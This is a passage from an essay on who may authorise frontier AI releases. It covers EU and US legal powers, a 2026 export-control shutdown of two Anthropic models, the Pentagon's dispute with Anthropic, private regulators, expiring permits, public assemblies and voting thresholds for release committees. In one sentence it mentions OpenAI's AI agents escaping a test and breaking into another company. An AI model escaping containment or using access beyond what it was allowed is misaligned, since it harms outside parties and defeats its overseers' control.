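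The Act does not require a developer to get approval before releasing a model, so the Commission will usually act after a release. It can have a hosted model withdrawn from Europe, but it can't recall published weights. Its powers also focus on models that companies place on the European market, so a developer could largely escape them by keeping a model for its own research in California or selling it everywhere except Europe.

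The European Commission is hard to replace. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, but it can't remove a single commissioner over a bad decision about AI. Parliament and the member states' governments can amend the AI Act, but normally only after the Commission proposes the change.

### A voluntary review and a compulsory shutdown

The United States has no equivalent statute. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30 days for this before a developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days,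 according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models the order covers based on their ability to attack computer systems, which officials measure with classified tests. A model that could help someone start an epidemic but had no unusual hacking ability would fall outside the review.

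The order gives the government no formal power to stop a release. Developers take part voluntarily, and the section on reviews rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. The president can cancel the arrangement with another order, as Trump cancelled his predecessor's main AI order on his first day back in office. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so neither developers nor members of the public can sue to make officials follow it.

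Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government stopped two models that Anthropic had released, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by another route. Officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards, and the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access for everyone who was not an American national, including people living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality as they connected, so it shut both models down worldwide, according to EINPresswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Commerce's order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

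The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the likely basis as a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department often does this for shipments of computer chips to China, but it had never done anything as broad as barring foreigners from using a model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also called the order unprecedented. If the 2018 law was the basis, Anthropic would have had few ways to fight the order, because Congress exempted most decisions under that law from ordinary judicial review.

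Anthropic said that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the order after 19 days. He cited his department's assessment of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The same department imposed the restriction, judged whether it was still needed and lifted it, much as OpenAI did with its own pauses.

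During the same weeks, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies, and OpenAI did so for two weeks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the result as a de facto and involuntary licensing regime. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached a similar conclusion, although the two think tanks are usually on opposite sides of American politics. A developer that has seen a competitor's models go offline has good reason to agree to a voluntary review.

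The administration completed the detailed framework for these reviews in August but kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may reasonably review dangerous models before release but objects to their doing so without public rules. She compares this with the export rules for encryption, which for decades set a public limit on how strong a product could be before it needed a licence, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. She wants published criteria for choosing models, written reasons, an appeal to another authority and yearly statistics. The lack of criteria also affects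 other businesses. About 100 organisations had early access to new models by August, and nobody outside the government knew how officials had chosen them.

De Mooy would also allow the release to go ahead if the review period ends without a decision. This would protect developers from waiting indefinitely, and a government that wanted to extend a restriction would have to name the law that allowed it. But the rule is risky when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because an understaffed agency could miss the deadline and have no way to correct the mistake.

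Anthropic said during the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider whether to require testing before release. A statute would be slower to change than an executive order, so developers could rely on it more and one president would find it harder to abandon.

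### State laws on audits

American states have mostly regulated the people who check AI developers. Illinois SB 315 provides for outside audits of frontier developers. The auditors report findings, but the company still decides whether to release its system. SB 315 is still stronger than the voluntary White House Accord, because a developer that dismisses a legally required auditor breaks the law.

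In California, SB 813 concerns private organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 concerns AI auditors. Public supervision of these verifiers and auditors addresses a weakness in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own arrangements, in which each company chooses who will judge it. But if a verifier rejects a model under such a scheme, it withholds a certificate, and the developer may still release the model. California's attorney general has a separate power over OpenAI through the charity that controls it.

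| Power | Can it stop a release? | Who can reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Usually only afterwards, by restricting or withdrawing a model in Europe | The Commission or the EU's courts; Parliament and the member states can amend the Act |
| Executive Order 14409 | No, since developers can refuse to take part | The president, at any time |
| The export-control order of June 2026 | Yes: it led Anthropic to shut down two models worldwide | The Commerce Department or the president; courts only to a limited extent |
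| Illinois SB 315 | No | The state legislature; Congress could override the law |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The state legislature; Congress could override them |

The only power in the table that quickly shut down a frontier model has the fewest public rules. The evidence needed to judge the shutdown is secret, so nobody outside the government can show whether it was justified or a mistake.

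### Private regulators with a public licence

Governments often lack the technical staff to supervise AI developers, and private bodies lack public authority. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes combining the two.

1. A legislature sets up a commission to license private regulators. Applicants must show technical and legal competence and independence from the industry.
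2. Each private regulator publishes standards for safety and security. Developers may choose one of the regulators or stay out of the scheme.
3. The regulator certifies a developer that meets its standards and audits it once a year.
4. The certified developer gains protection from lawsuits over injury or damage that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the regulator revokes its certificate for breaking the standards.
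6. The commission audits the private regulators, renews their licences periodically, and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent.

For example, if a fraudster used a certified company's model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner could sue the fraudster but not the developer. The protection would not apply if the developer's own AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. It also wouldn't cover breaches of consumer or civil rights statutes.

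Ball argues that people who provide a basic technology shouldn't be liable for every misuse of it. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and an electricity company isn't liable for a crime that a customer commits with a computer. Without liability protection, judges and juries with no knowledge of AI would write the first safety standards, one lawsuit at a time. The comparison with electricity is imperfect because a developer can train its model to refuse criminal requests, and an electricity company can't do the same with its current. Ball himself says that frontier developers must take the main responsibility for tasks that include monitoring for illicit requests and making safeguards resistant to attack.

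A scheme with several private regulators could start a race to the bottom, in which developers choose whichever regulator demands the least. Ball would discourage this by penalising all of a regulator's clients if the regulator fails. Suppose Company A and Company B both choose Regulator C, which is known to be lenient. Company A has good safeguards. A criminal uses Company B's model to shut down a chain of hospitals, and investigators find that Regulator C had ignored Company B's weak safeguards. The commission revokes Regulator C's licence. Both companies then lose their protection from lawsuits, even though Company A's model had nothing to do with the attack.

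This threat works only if the commission is likely enough to carry it out. Suppose a stricter regulator would cost Company A an extra $20 million a year, and losing its protection would cost it $500 million in lawsuits. If Regulator C has a 2% chance of losing its licence in any year, choosing it costs Company A an expected $10 million a year, so Regulator C is cheaper. At 5%, the expected cost is $25 million, and Company A should choose the stricter regulator.

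The commission may be most reluctant to act when a regulator is large. If Regulator C had certified OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits on the same day. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. But his outline gives the commission no lesser penalty, so it might tolerate moderate negligence for years. A power to fine a regulator or suspend it from taking new clients would let the commission act before the misconduct was serious enough to justify revocation.

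The scheme avoids the main objection in *Carter Coal* because developers join by choice, so no company has to obey its competitors. Ball would fill the commission with the heads of certain agencies and with appointees of Congress and the president, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress can't itself appoint officials who enforce federal law. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the other commissioners at will, and could then threaten a private regulator's licence by threatening to dismiss them. Ball tries to limit political interference by denying the commission broad power to make rules, but the commission would keep an absolute right to revoke licences.

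The scheme can't stop a release, because a developer that loses its certificate can still sell the model if it is willing to face lawsuits. Developers agree to the exchange, but the pensioner loses her right to sue them without having agreed to anything. A legislature could decide on her behalf that better safety standards are worth that loss. For disasters above a certain level of damage, such as $500 million, Ball offers a compromise in which courts would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, but victims could try to prove otherwise. The pensioner's loss is far too small to qualify. Ball also considers applying the same presumption to every claim, which would let her sue, but he expects that some developers would then stay out of the scheme.

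### Permits that expire

Under Ball's scheme, a developer keeps its certificate until somebody finds a fault. A permit can instead lapse unless the developer shows again that the system is safe. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes digital certificates of this kind, with expiry dates. Each covers a particular system in a particular place and use, such as a model that sorts emergency patients in one hospital. It may carry conditions, for example that a doctor can overrule the model. An authority can suspend or revoke the certificate after a serious incident, a change in how the model behaves or a change in the law.

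Saparning would decide whether to certify a system by scoring it from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and the quality of its records. In dangerous settings, every score must reach a minimum, so good records cannot make up for a missing off switch. Suppose the minimum is 75 and the hospital's model scores 90, 85, 88, 60 and 92. Its average is 83, but the hospital may not use it because the 60 for human control is too low.

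As written, Saparning's scoring rule would pass more dangerous systems more easily, because it defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm but requires that score to be high. The rule makes sense only if the scales for risk and for effects on third parties are reversed. Even then, it can't determine how much danger is acceptable. Each jurisdiction sets its own minimum scores, and its authority to do so must come from somewhere other than the software.

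De Mooy and Saparning make opposite choices about what should happen if an official does nothing. De Mooy's time limit lets the developer release its model once the government's review period has passed, while Saparning's certificate requires the hospital to stop using the model once its permission has expired. An expiring permit would not help with published weights, but it suits a hosted model that its developer keeps changing, because a test from January may be a poor guide to the model in June. However, if thousands of hospitals rely on one model and the authority is late with renewals, the lapse could endanger patients, so a short extension with tighter restrictions would be safer than an automatic shutdown.

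A government must also decide whether to license a use, a model or a company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses the computing-power limit in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, to show how quickly a rule about models can become outdated. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and programming but would almost certainly have fallen below the limit. The paper proposes regulating any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing. A regulator could then examine models used only internally, which a permit for public release would miss. But revoking a company's only licence would stop its safe products along with the dangerous one, so a regulator would also need the power to halt a single model.

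### When a government wants fewer restrictions

A state may use its power over developers to punish caution as well as recklessness. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The company's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to include the words "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

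On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems created a significant risk to its supply chain. Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. It also barred contractors from using them in their work for the department, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

The department feared that Anthropic could change Claude so that it refused a task during a military operation. Majority rule partly supports the department's position, since Congress and the president answer to voters for how the armed forces fight, and Anthropic's directors do not. An army can also reasonably refuse to rely on equipment that its supplier could disable.

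Anthropic replied that it had been open about its terms and that the government was punishing it for its views. A company that declines to sell its product for a certain purpose isn't claiming to govern anyone, and the department could have bought another model. The ban on contractors went further than choosing another supplier, because it controlled which tools other businesses could use in their work for the department.

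Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation made under the first statute, which requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She found that Anthropic's honest enforcement of a contract did not fit that description. She also found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticising the government, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

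In the latest ruling, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington went the other way and upheld the exclusion under the second statute by two votes to one. That statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a risk of this kind.

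The two rulings can both stand because the statutes are worded differently, and the majority in Washington accepted the result in California. The exclusion applies to the Department of Defense and its contractors but not to the rest of the federal government. Hegseth could lift it, Congress could change the statute, and Anthropic was considering asking for further review.

The majority's reading could apply well beyond this dispute, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The department would still have to show that a particular refusal endangered national security and that no milder measure would be enough. But a developer that adds a safeguard now has to consider whether a large government customer might treat it as manipulation.

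Anthropic kept its terms despite the department's order and lost the contract. A government that also controlled licences could ask for much more. If Anthropic had needed the administration's permission to release Claude, refusing would have put its whole business at risk. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned reporters that officials could use measures such as those in Executive Order 14409 against companies in conflict with the administration. Just Security noted that some people suspected this had happened in June, when the government restricted only Anthropic's models. The June order is secret, so that suspicion cannot be confirmed or dismissed.

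A licensing law could reduce the danger that an agency will refuse a permit because of a developer's contract terms or political opinions by listing the permitted grounds for refusal and excluding both. The right to appeal to a court would matter more here than in an ordinary safety dispute, because a president who wants a contract restriction lifted may also be able to dismiss the regulator.

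## Asking the public for consent

A licensing law leaves the decision to officials, whom voters choose only indirectly. A developer or government can also ask members of the public directly for their views, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all done since 2023. These companies consulted people but did not ask for their consent. A surgeon who asks a patient what music she would like during an operation is consulting her, but he needs her consent to operate and can't go ahead if she refuses.

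When an AI company asks a thousand people how its chatbot should discuss politics, their answers may improve the model, but the company hasn't asked whether to release it. Even a question about release would be consultation rather than consent if the company could ignore a "no". And since nobody can consent for a stranger, the thousand people can at most represent everyone else, as a jury does.

### OpenAI's questions about behaviour

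In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Its announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), states that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". But OpenAI limited the grants to questions about how models behave, such as when an assistant may give medical advice, because it could test a change in behaviour by comparing two versions of a model. It also said that the results would not bind it, "at least for now".

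OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams applied and that each winner had to involve at least 500 people. One team, Collective Dialogues, produced guidelines that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported, even on vaccine information. But in each of the team's sessions, a few people thought it wrong to restrict an assistant's answers to certain questions at all, and the majority outvoted them. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. A company seeking approval could therefore improve its chances by recruiting participants online and choosing when to ask them.

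OpenAI then formed a team to build public input into its models. In 2025 the team compared the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries with the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

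That figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it seems, because OpenAI did not ask participants to review the document, and a different AI model might have interpreted the document differently. Where people disagreed with the rankings, researchers and AI models drafted changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some changes, postponed others and set the rest aside. The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

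### A constitution drafted by the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops methods of public participation, to have members of the public draft one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers excluded people who had not read about or discussed generative AI, because participants in trials without this filter had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. The participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on them.

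The moderators removed duplicates and unsuitable proposals, leaving 275. One rejected proposal, quoted in Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, would have barred people with a criminal record from using AI. It may have been a bad idea, but it concerned who may use a model, which is a deployment decision.

Software sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers then scored each rule by multiplying the estimated chance that a member of each group would agree with it:

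Score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

A rule needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution, which meant roughly 85% support in each group if both groups liked it equally. A rule supported by 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group would score only 0.38 and fail, even though about three-quarters of all participants agreed with it. The smaller group could therefore keep out a rule that most people wanted, which made the process stricter than majority rule, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as a kind of majority rule.

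This method leaves out whatever the groups dispute. One proposal put the common good above individual rights, another put individual liberty above collective welfare, and the constitution included neither. A company can't leave out a disputed question when it decides whether to release a finished model, because it has to either release the model or wait.

Anthropic trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, including disability. In March 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its commercial models, according to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*.

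In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a longer document that explains its reasoning. In *Claude's new constitution*, the company said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but it mentioned no new public process. Anthropic didn't need permission from the 1,002 participants to replace the document that contained their principle.

### Forums and assemblies

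Several other exercises gave people time to discuss AI before answering.

| Date and organiser | Who took part | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023, Meta and Stanford University | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should interact with people and advise them |
| October 2024, Meta and Stanford | 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How far AI agents should personalise their help |
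| October 2025, Stanford | 202 people across the United States and 52 from Colorado | A Colorado law on software that makes decisions about consumers |
| November 2025, Stanford with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies | 503 people in India and the United States | What AI agents should do, and under what controls |
| November 2025, the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Geneva | 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland | How society should govern AI |

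None of these subjects is whether a company should release a particular model.

Stanford uses a method called Deliberative Polling (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *People Shaping AI*), in which participants receive balanced information, discuss it in small groups and question experts. In the 2023 forum, answers to some questions shifted by as much as 20.5% (Broxmeyer, 2024, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*). For the Colorado exercise, the researchers also surveyed control groups (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*), which help to show whether the discussion itself changed people's minds.

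Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, wrote that the company's teams were reviewing the 2023 findings for possible use in planning future work. Meta says more generally that it publishes updates on what it has done and that its forums "inform product and policy decisions", which leaves it free to act against the answers participants give.

The Swiss assembly's randomly chosen members made 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and human control. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* offers them to policymakers as a "compass", so no government has to adopt them. A one-day meeting of 99 people in Edinburgh in spring 2026 led to a report recommending a citizens' assembly on AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

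### How the question shapes the answer

In June 2023, 1,000 demographically representative Americans ranked endings to the sentence "When it comes to making AI safe for the public ...". They ranked oversight and understanding near the top and worries about excessive regulation at the bottom. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* concludes that people "categorically reject" a Wild West approach. But the prompt already specified safety as the aim. If it had begun "When it comes to getting new medicines from AI", participants might have ranked worries about regulation higher. OpenAI had agreed to consider and respond to the results, and it met six of the participants.

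In November 2025, Meta asked 550 people in India and the United States a more direct question about authority: "Who should decide the rules or norms that govern this technology?" The technology was wearable devices, so the answers can't be taken as views on frontier models. The question was also only about rules, and someone may want a legislature to write the rules for AI but still be content for companies to decide on each release.

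Adding a condition to a question can also change the answer. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but were more open to it if the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. A company could truthfully quote either response while leaving out the other.

In the earlier example of the release committee, the wording of a poll question could matter a great deal. A pollster could ask whether the company should release a model that would speed up drug research worldwide, or describe the same model as having a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone start a deadly epidemic. Discussion reduces this problem because participants hear both descriptions, but whoever writes their briefing can still influence them through its wording.

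### Giving an assembly a real vote

A legislature could forbid the release of certain models until a randomly chosen assembly had approved them. Unlike OpenAI's employees in 2023, most members would have no shares in the developer at risk. Every resident would have the same chance of being chosen, which comes close to the equal say that Christiano considers essential. The members would also have time to question the people who tested the model, which few voters in a referendum would do.

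The French Citizens' Convention for Climate shows why supporters want the vote to be binding. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) praises the convention for turning an emissions target into specific policies while considering who would bear the burden. President Macron had promised to pass on its proposals unfiltered, but he rejected some, and his government weakened others. A British petition in 2025 tried to prevent this for AI by demanding a national assembly whose recommendations the government "must enact". It closed with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, though the low number may mean only that hardly anyone had heard of it.

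An assembly that casts a binding vote needs more members than one that only makes proposals. Suppose 55% of the population would oppose a release after studying the evidence. A random assembly of 40, the size of the Swiss one, would have a majority in favour about one time in five. With 500 members, that would happen about one time in a hundred.

Speed is the most obvious difficulty. Xiyue thinks assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires specialists and a quick answer. No assembly could replace the OpenAI staff who have 30 minutes to decide whether an alarm is false. Releases usually allow more time. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* claims that Taiwan implemented democratic procedures for governing AI within a few weeks. A delay of that length would be tolerable for many releases, since Anthropic postponed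 a training run for six weeks.

A standing panel would be faster because its members would already know the subject. The same recommendations propose a global assembly whose members would serve for no more than two or three years and give several hours a week. But a standing panel would be easier to manipulate. If a two-month delay would cost a developer $2 billion, the developer would have a strong reason to court the panel's members and years to learn who they are. The organisers could reduce this danger by drawing a smaller jury from the panel shortly before each vote.

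Whoever writes the briefing also has influence. For the 2025 forum on AI agents, Stanford had academics and civil society groups check the materials for balance. An assembly with a binding vote would need at least this check, as well as organisers who are independent of the developer. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI itself warned of "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people mainly to look as though it has listened.

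Secrecy is a harder problem. Members judging a model that might help someone make a weapon may need to see test results that would also help make it. Courts sometimes hear sensitive evidence in private, but 500 people are more likely to leak it than five. Xiyue would largely avoid the problem by having an assembly decide in advance how much risk society should accept and set limits on what officials may do in an emergency. Afterwards, an assembly would review whether institutions had kept to them.

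An assembly could, for instance, vote without seeing secret test results that no company may release a model with more than a one-in-ten-thousand chance of causing an epidemic. The committee's model, with an estimated chance of one in a thousand, would then have to wait for better safeguards. But because release would depend on the estimate, a developer that wanted to release the model could look for reasons to lower it to one in eleven thousand, so someone independent would have to check the figure.

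American law would probably favour this arrangement too. Congress could let the assembly propose a limit and a federal agency adopt it, much as a commission approved prices under the coal scheme the Supreme Court upheld in 1940. But a president who disliked the limit could probably dismiss the agency's head, and the assembly's vote would again be only advisory.

None of this gives the farmer in Peru a vote. Anthropic acknowledged that its American sample did not represent the world. OpenAI's 2025 survey reached 19 countries, but about a third of participants lived in the United States, and all had to read English. A global assembly of 1,000 people drawn in proportion to population would include about 40 Americans and four Peruvians. But an American company would have no legal duty to obey the assembly unless the United States agreed.

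A national assembly could help the farmer by counting deaths abroad the same as deaths at home when it sets a limit. He still wouldn't have consented, and he would depend on the goodwill of strangers, but the company that wants to release the model wouldn't be paying them.

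## Voting rules for stopping a release and for revoking authority

A body with authority over releases may vote to halt a frontier model, and the people who gave that body its authority may vote to overrule the halt, replace the members or abolish the body. A company could set a low threshold for halting a model and a high one for abolishing the committee that halted it, or the reverse, so each threshold needs its own justification.

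### The case for a simple majority

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about groups that vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 70% of the time, a group of three is right 78% of the time, a group of five 84% and a group of eleven 92%. If each member is right only 40% of the time, a group of five is right 32% of the time, and larger groups do even worse.

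The theorem applies only if a correct answer exists before anyone votes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. There may be no correct answer to whether new medicines justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic. The theorem applies better to a narrower question, such as whether a model exceeds a limit a legislature has already set.

Another argument for majorities doesn't depend on a correct answer. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions:

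- Anonymity: it makes no difference who casts which vote.
- Neutrality: if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too.
- Decisiveness: any set of votes produces a result, even if the result is a tie.
- Positive responsiveness: if the options are tied and one voter changes her mind in favour of one of them, that option wins.

Critics of supermajorities use May's theorem against them. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* points out that supermajorities break the theorem's neutrality condition but still satisfy anonymity. If a release needs four votes out of five, each member's vote counts equally, but two votes against the release defeat three in favour.

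A neutral voting rule treats both options alike, which makes sense when flat owners choose between two colours for their hallway. Neutrality is harder to defend when a committee decides whether to publish a model's weights, because the committee can reverse a decision to wait but not a decision to publish. Criminal courts also treat their two possible verdicts differently. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* cites the English jurist William Blackstone's view that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, which is a natural reason to require more votes to convict than to acquit.

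The right threshold depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it does, as well as on whether the harm can be reversed. Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a medicine.

### A committee of five

Suppose each member of the release committee is right 70% of the time, whether the model is safe or unsafe, and that their errors are independent. If two votes are enough to halt a model, an unsafe one gets through only when no more than one member votes to halt it:

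0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 3.1%

A safe model has a 47.2% chance of attracting at least two mistaken votes to halt it. Suppose also that 5% of models are unsafe and that a bad release does 100 times as much harm as a needless halt. Counting one needless halt as a cost of 1, the expected cost per model is:

0.05 × 100 × P(unsafe model released) + 0.95 × 1 × P(safe model halted)

| Votes needed to halt | Unsafe model released | Safe model halted | Expected cost |
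|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 83.2% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 47.2% | 0.60 |
| 3 (simple majority) | 16.3% | 16.3% | 0.97 |
| 4 | 47.2% | 3.1% | 2.39 |
| 5 | 83.2% | 0.2% | 4.16 |

The best threshold here is two votes to halt. A simple majority makes the fewest total mistakes when safe and unsafe models are equally common, but it lets through about five times as many unsafe models as the two-vote threshold. Its loss is also slightly higher than the 0.95 that would result from halting every model without a vote.

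The figures of 5% and 100 are invented, and the best threshold depends on them. If 5% of models are unsafe, a simple majority is best when a bad release does between about 8 and 44 times as much harm as a needless halt. Requiring two votes to halt is best from 44 to about 241 times, and above that a single member should be able to halt the model. A developer could therefore reasonably set different thresholds for different decisions. It might require all five members to approve publishing weights, but only three to approve a hosted service, which it can withdraw.

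The assumption that members judge both safe and unsafe models correctly 70% of the time also matters. Because 95% of the models are safe, a member who approved every model would be right 95% of the time but would never catch an unsafe one.

A low threshold halts nearly half of the safe models, but a halt can be temporary. Suppose two votes halt a model for a month while evaluators run more tests, after which a simple majority decides. If the tests make each member right 90% of the time, and errors in the later vote are independent of earlier ones, an unsafe model has a 3.9% chance of release across both votes, and a safe one has a 0.4% chance of staying halted. If the month produces no better evidence and members vote again with 70% accuracy, the second vote gives an unsafe model another chance to pass, and its overall chance of release rises to 18.9%.

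The wording of the rule can matter when someone is absent. If all five members vote, "two votes halt a release" and "a release needs four votes" mean the same thing. If one member is ill and the others split three to one in favour, the release goes ahead under the first wording but not under the second. An executive who can leave seats empty would prefer the first wording, since it lets releases go ahead.

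### Errors that members share

The members' errors are unlikely to be independent. A secret ballot keeps them from copying one another, but it doesn't help if all five have read the same misleading test report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other causes of error that voters can share, including concepts and methods they have in common and noise or heat in the room.

Suppose the five members all follow the same report on half of the models and judge the other half independently, and that the report, like each member's own judgment, is right 70% of the time. With a two-vote threshold, the chance of releasing an unsafe model rises from 3.1% to 16.5%, and the expected loss doubles to 1.19. Two votes is still the best threshold, but halting every model would now have a lower expected loss. If the members always followed the report, changing the threshold would make no difference.

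Adding members doesn't correct a shared error. In a later version of Condorcet's theorem, which allows for evidence that is sometimes misleading, larger groups still do better but never become infallible, because no group can do better than its evidence. New members may also be less competent than the existing ones. A single evaluator who was right 90% of the time would have an expected loss of about 0.60, the same as five independent members who were each right 70% of the time and used the two-vote rule.

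Giving members different evidence would help more. For example, a second team could test the model with its own methods. Discussion then lets each member consider what the others found, but it also makes their judgements more alike, so a unanimous vote after a long meeting is weaker evidence than five people reaching the same view separately.

### Members who vote tactically

Voters who all want the right result may still vote against their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed this in *Convicting the Innocent* for juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts may reason that in that case the others must have seen good evidence of guilt, and so vote to convict too. Requiring unanimity can therefore fail to protect the innocent, and a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent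 defendant.

The same can happen on a release committee if one vote is enough to halt a model. A member who sees a warning sign can change the result only if her four colleagues approve the model, which suggests that they saw no warning. With the figures above, if only one of the five members sees a warning sign, the model has a 0.4% chance of being unsafe. Releasing it has an expected loss of about 0.4, compared with about 1 for halting it, so she has reason to approve.

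If every member always ignored a warning, though, unanimous approval would be no evidence of safety. In equilibrium, when all members vote strategically and reason in the same way, a member who sees a warning votes to halt 86% of the time. The chance of releasing an unsafe model is then 1.0%, compared with 0.2% under honest voting. With twelve members it is 1.2%, compared with about one in two million under honest voting.

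With a two-vote threshold, members of this committee have no reason to vote tactically. A member's vote matters only if exactly one colleague votes to halt. In that case, if she has also seen a warning, the model has a 2.2% chance of being unsafe and halting has the lower expected loss; otherwise, releasing it does. With a three-vote threshold, a member who saw nothing wrong might be tempted to vote to halt.

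People do vote like this in laboratories. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six. When conviction required a unanimous vote, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. The theory explained individual votes well, but the groups' decisions did not fully match it.

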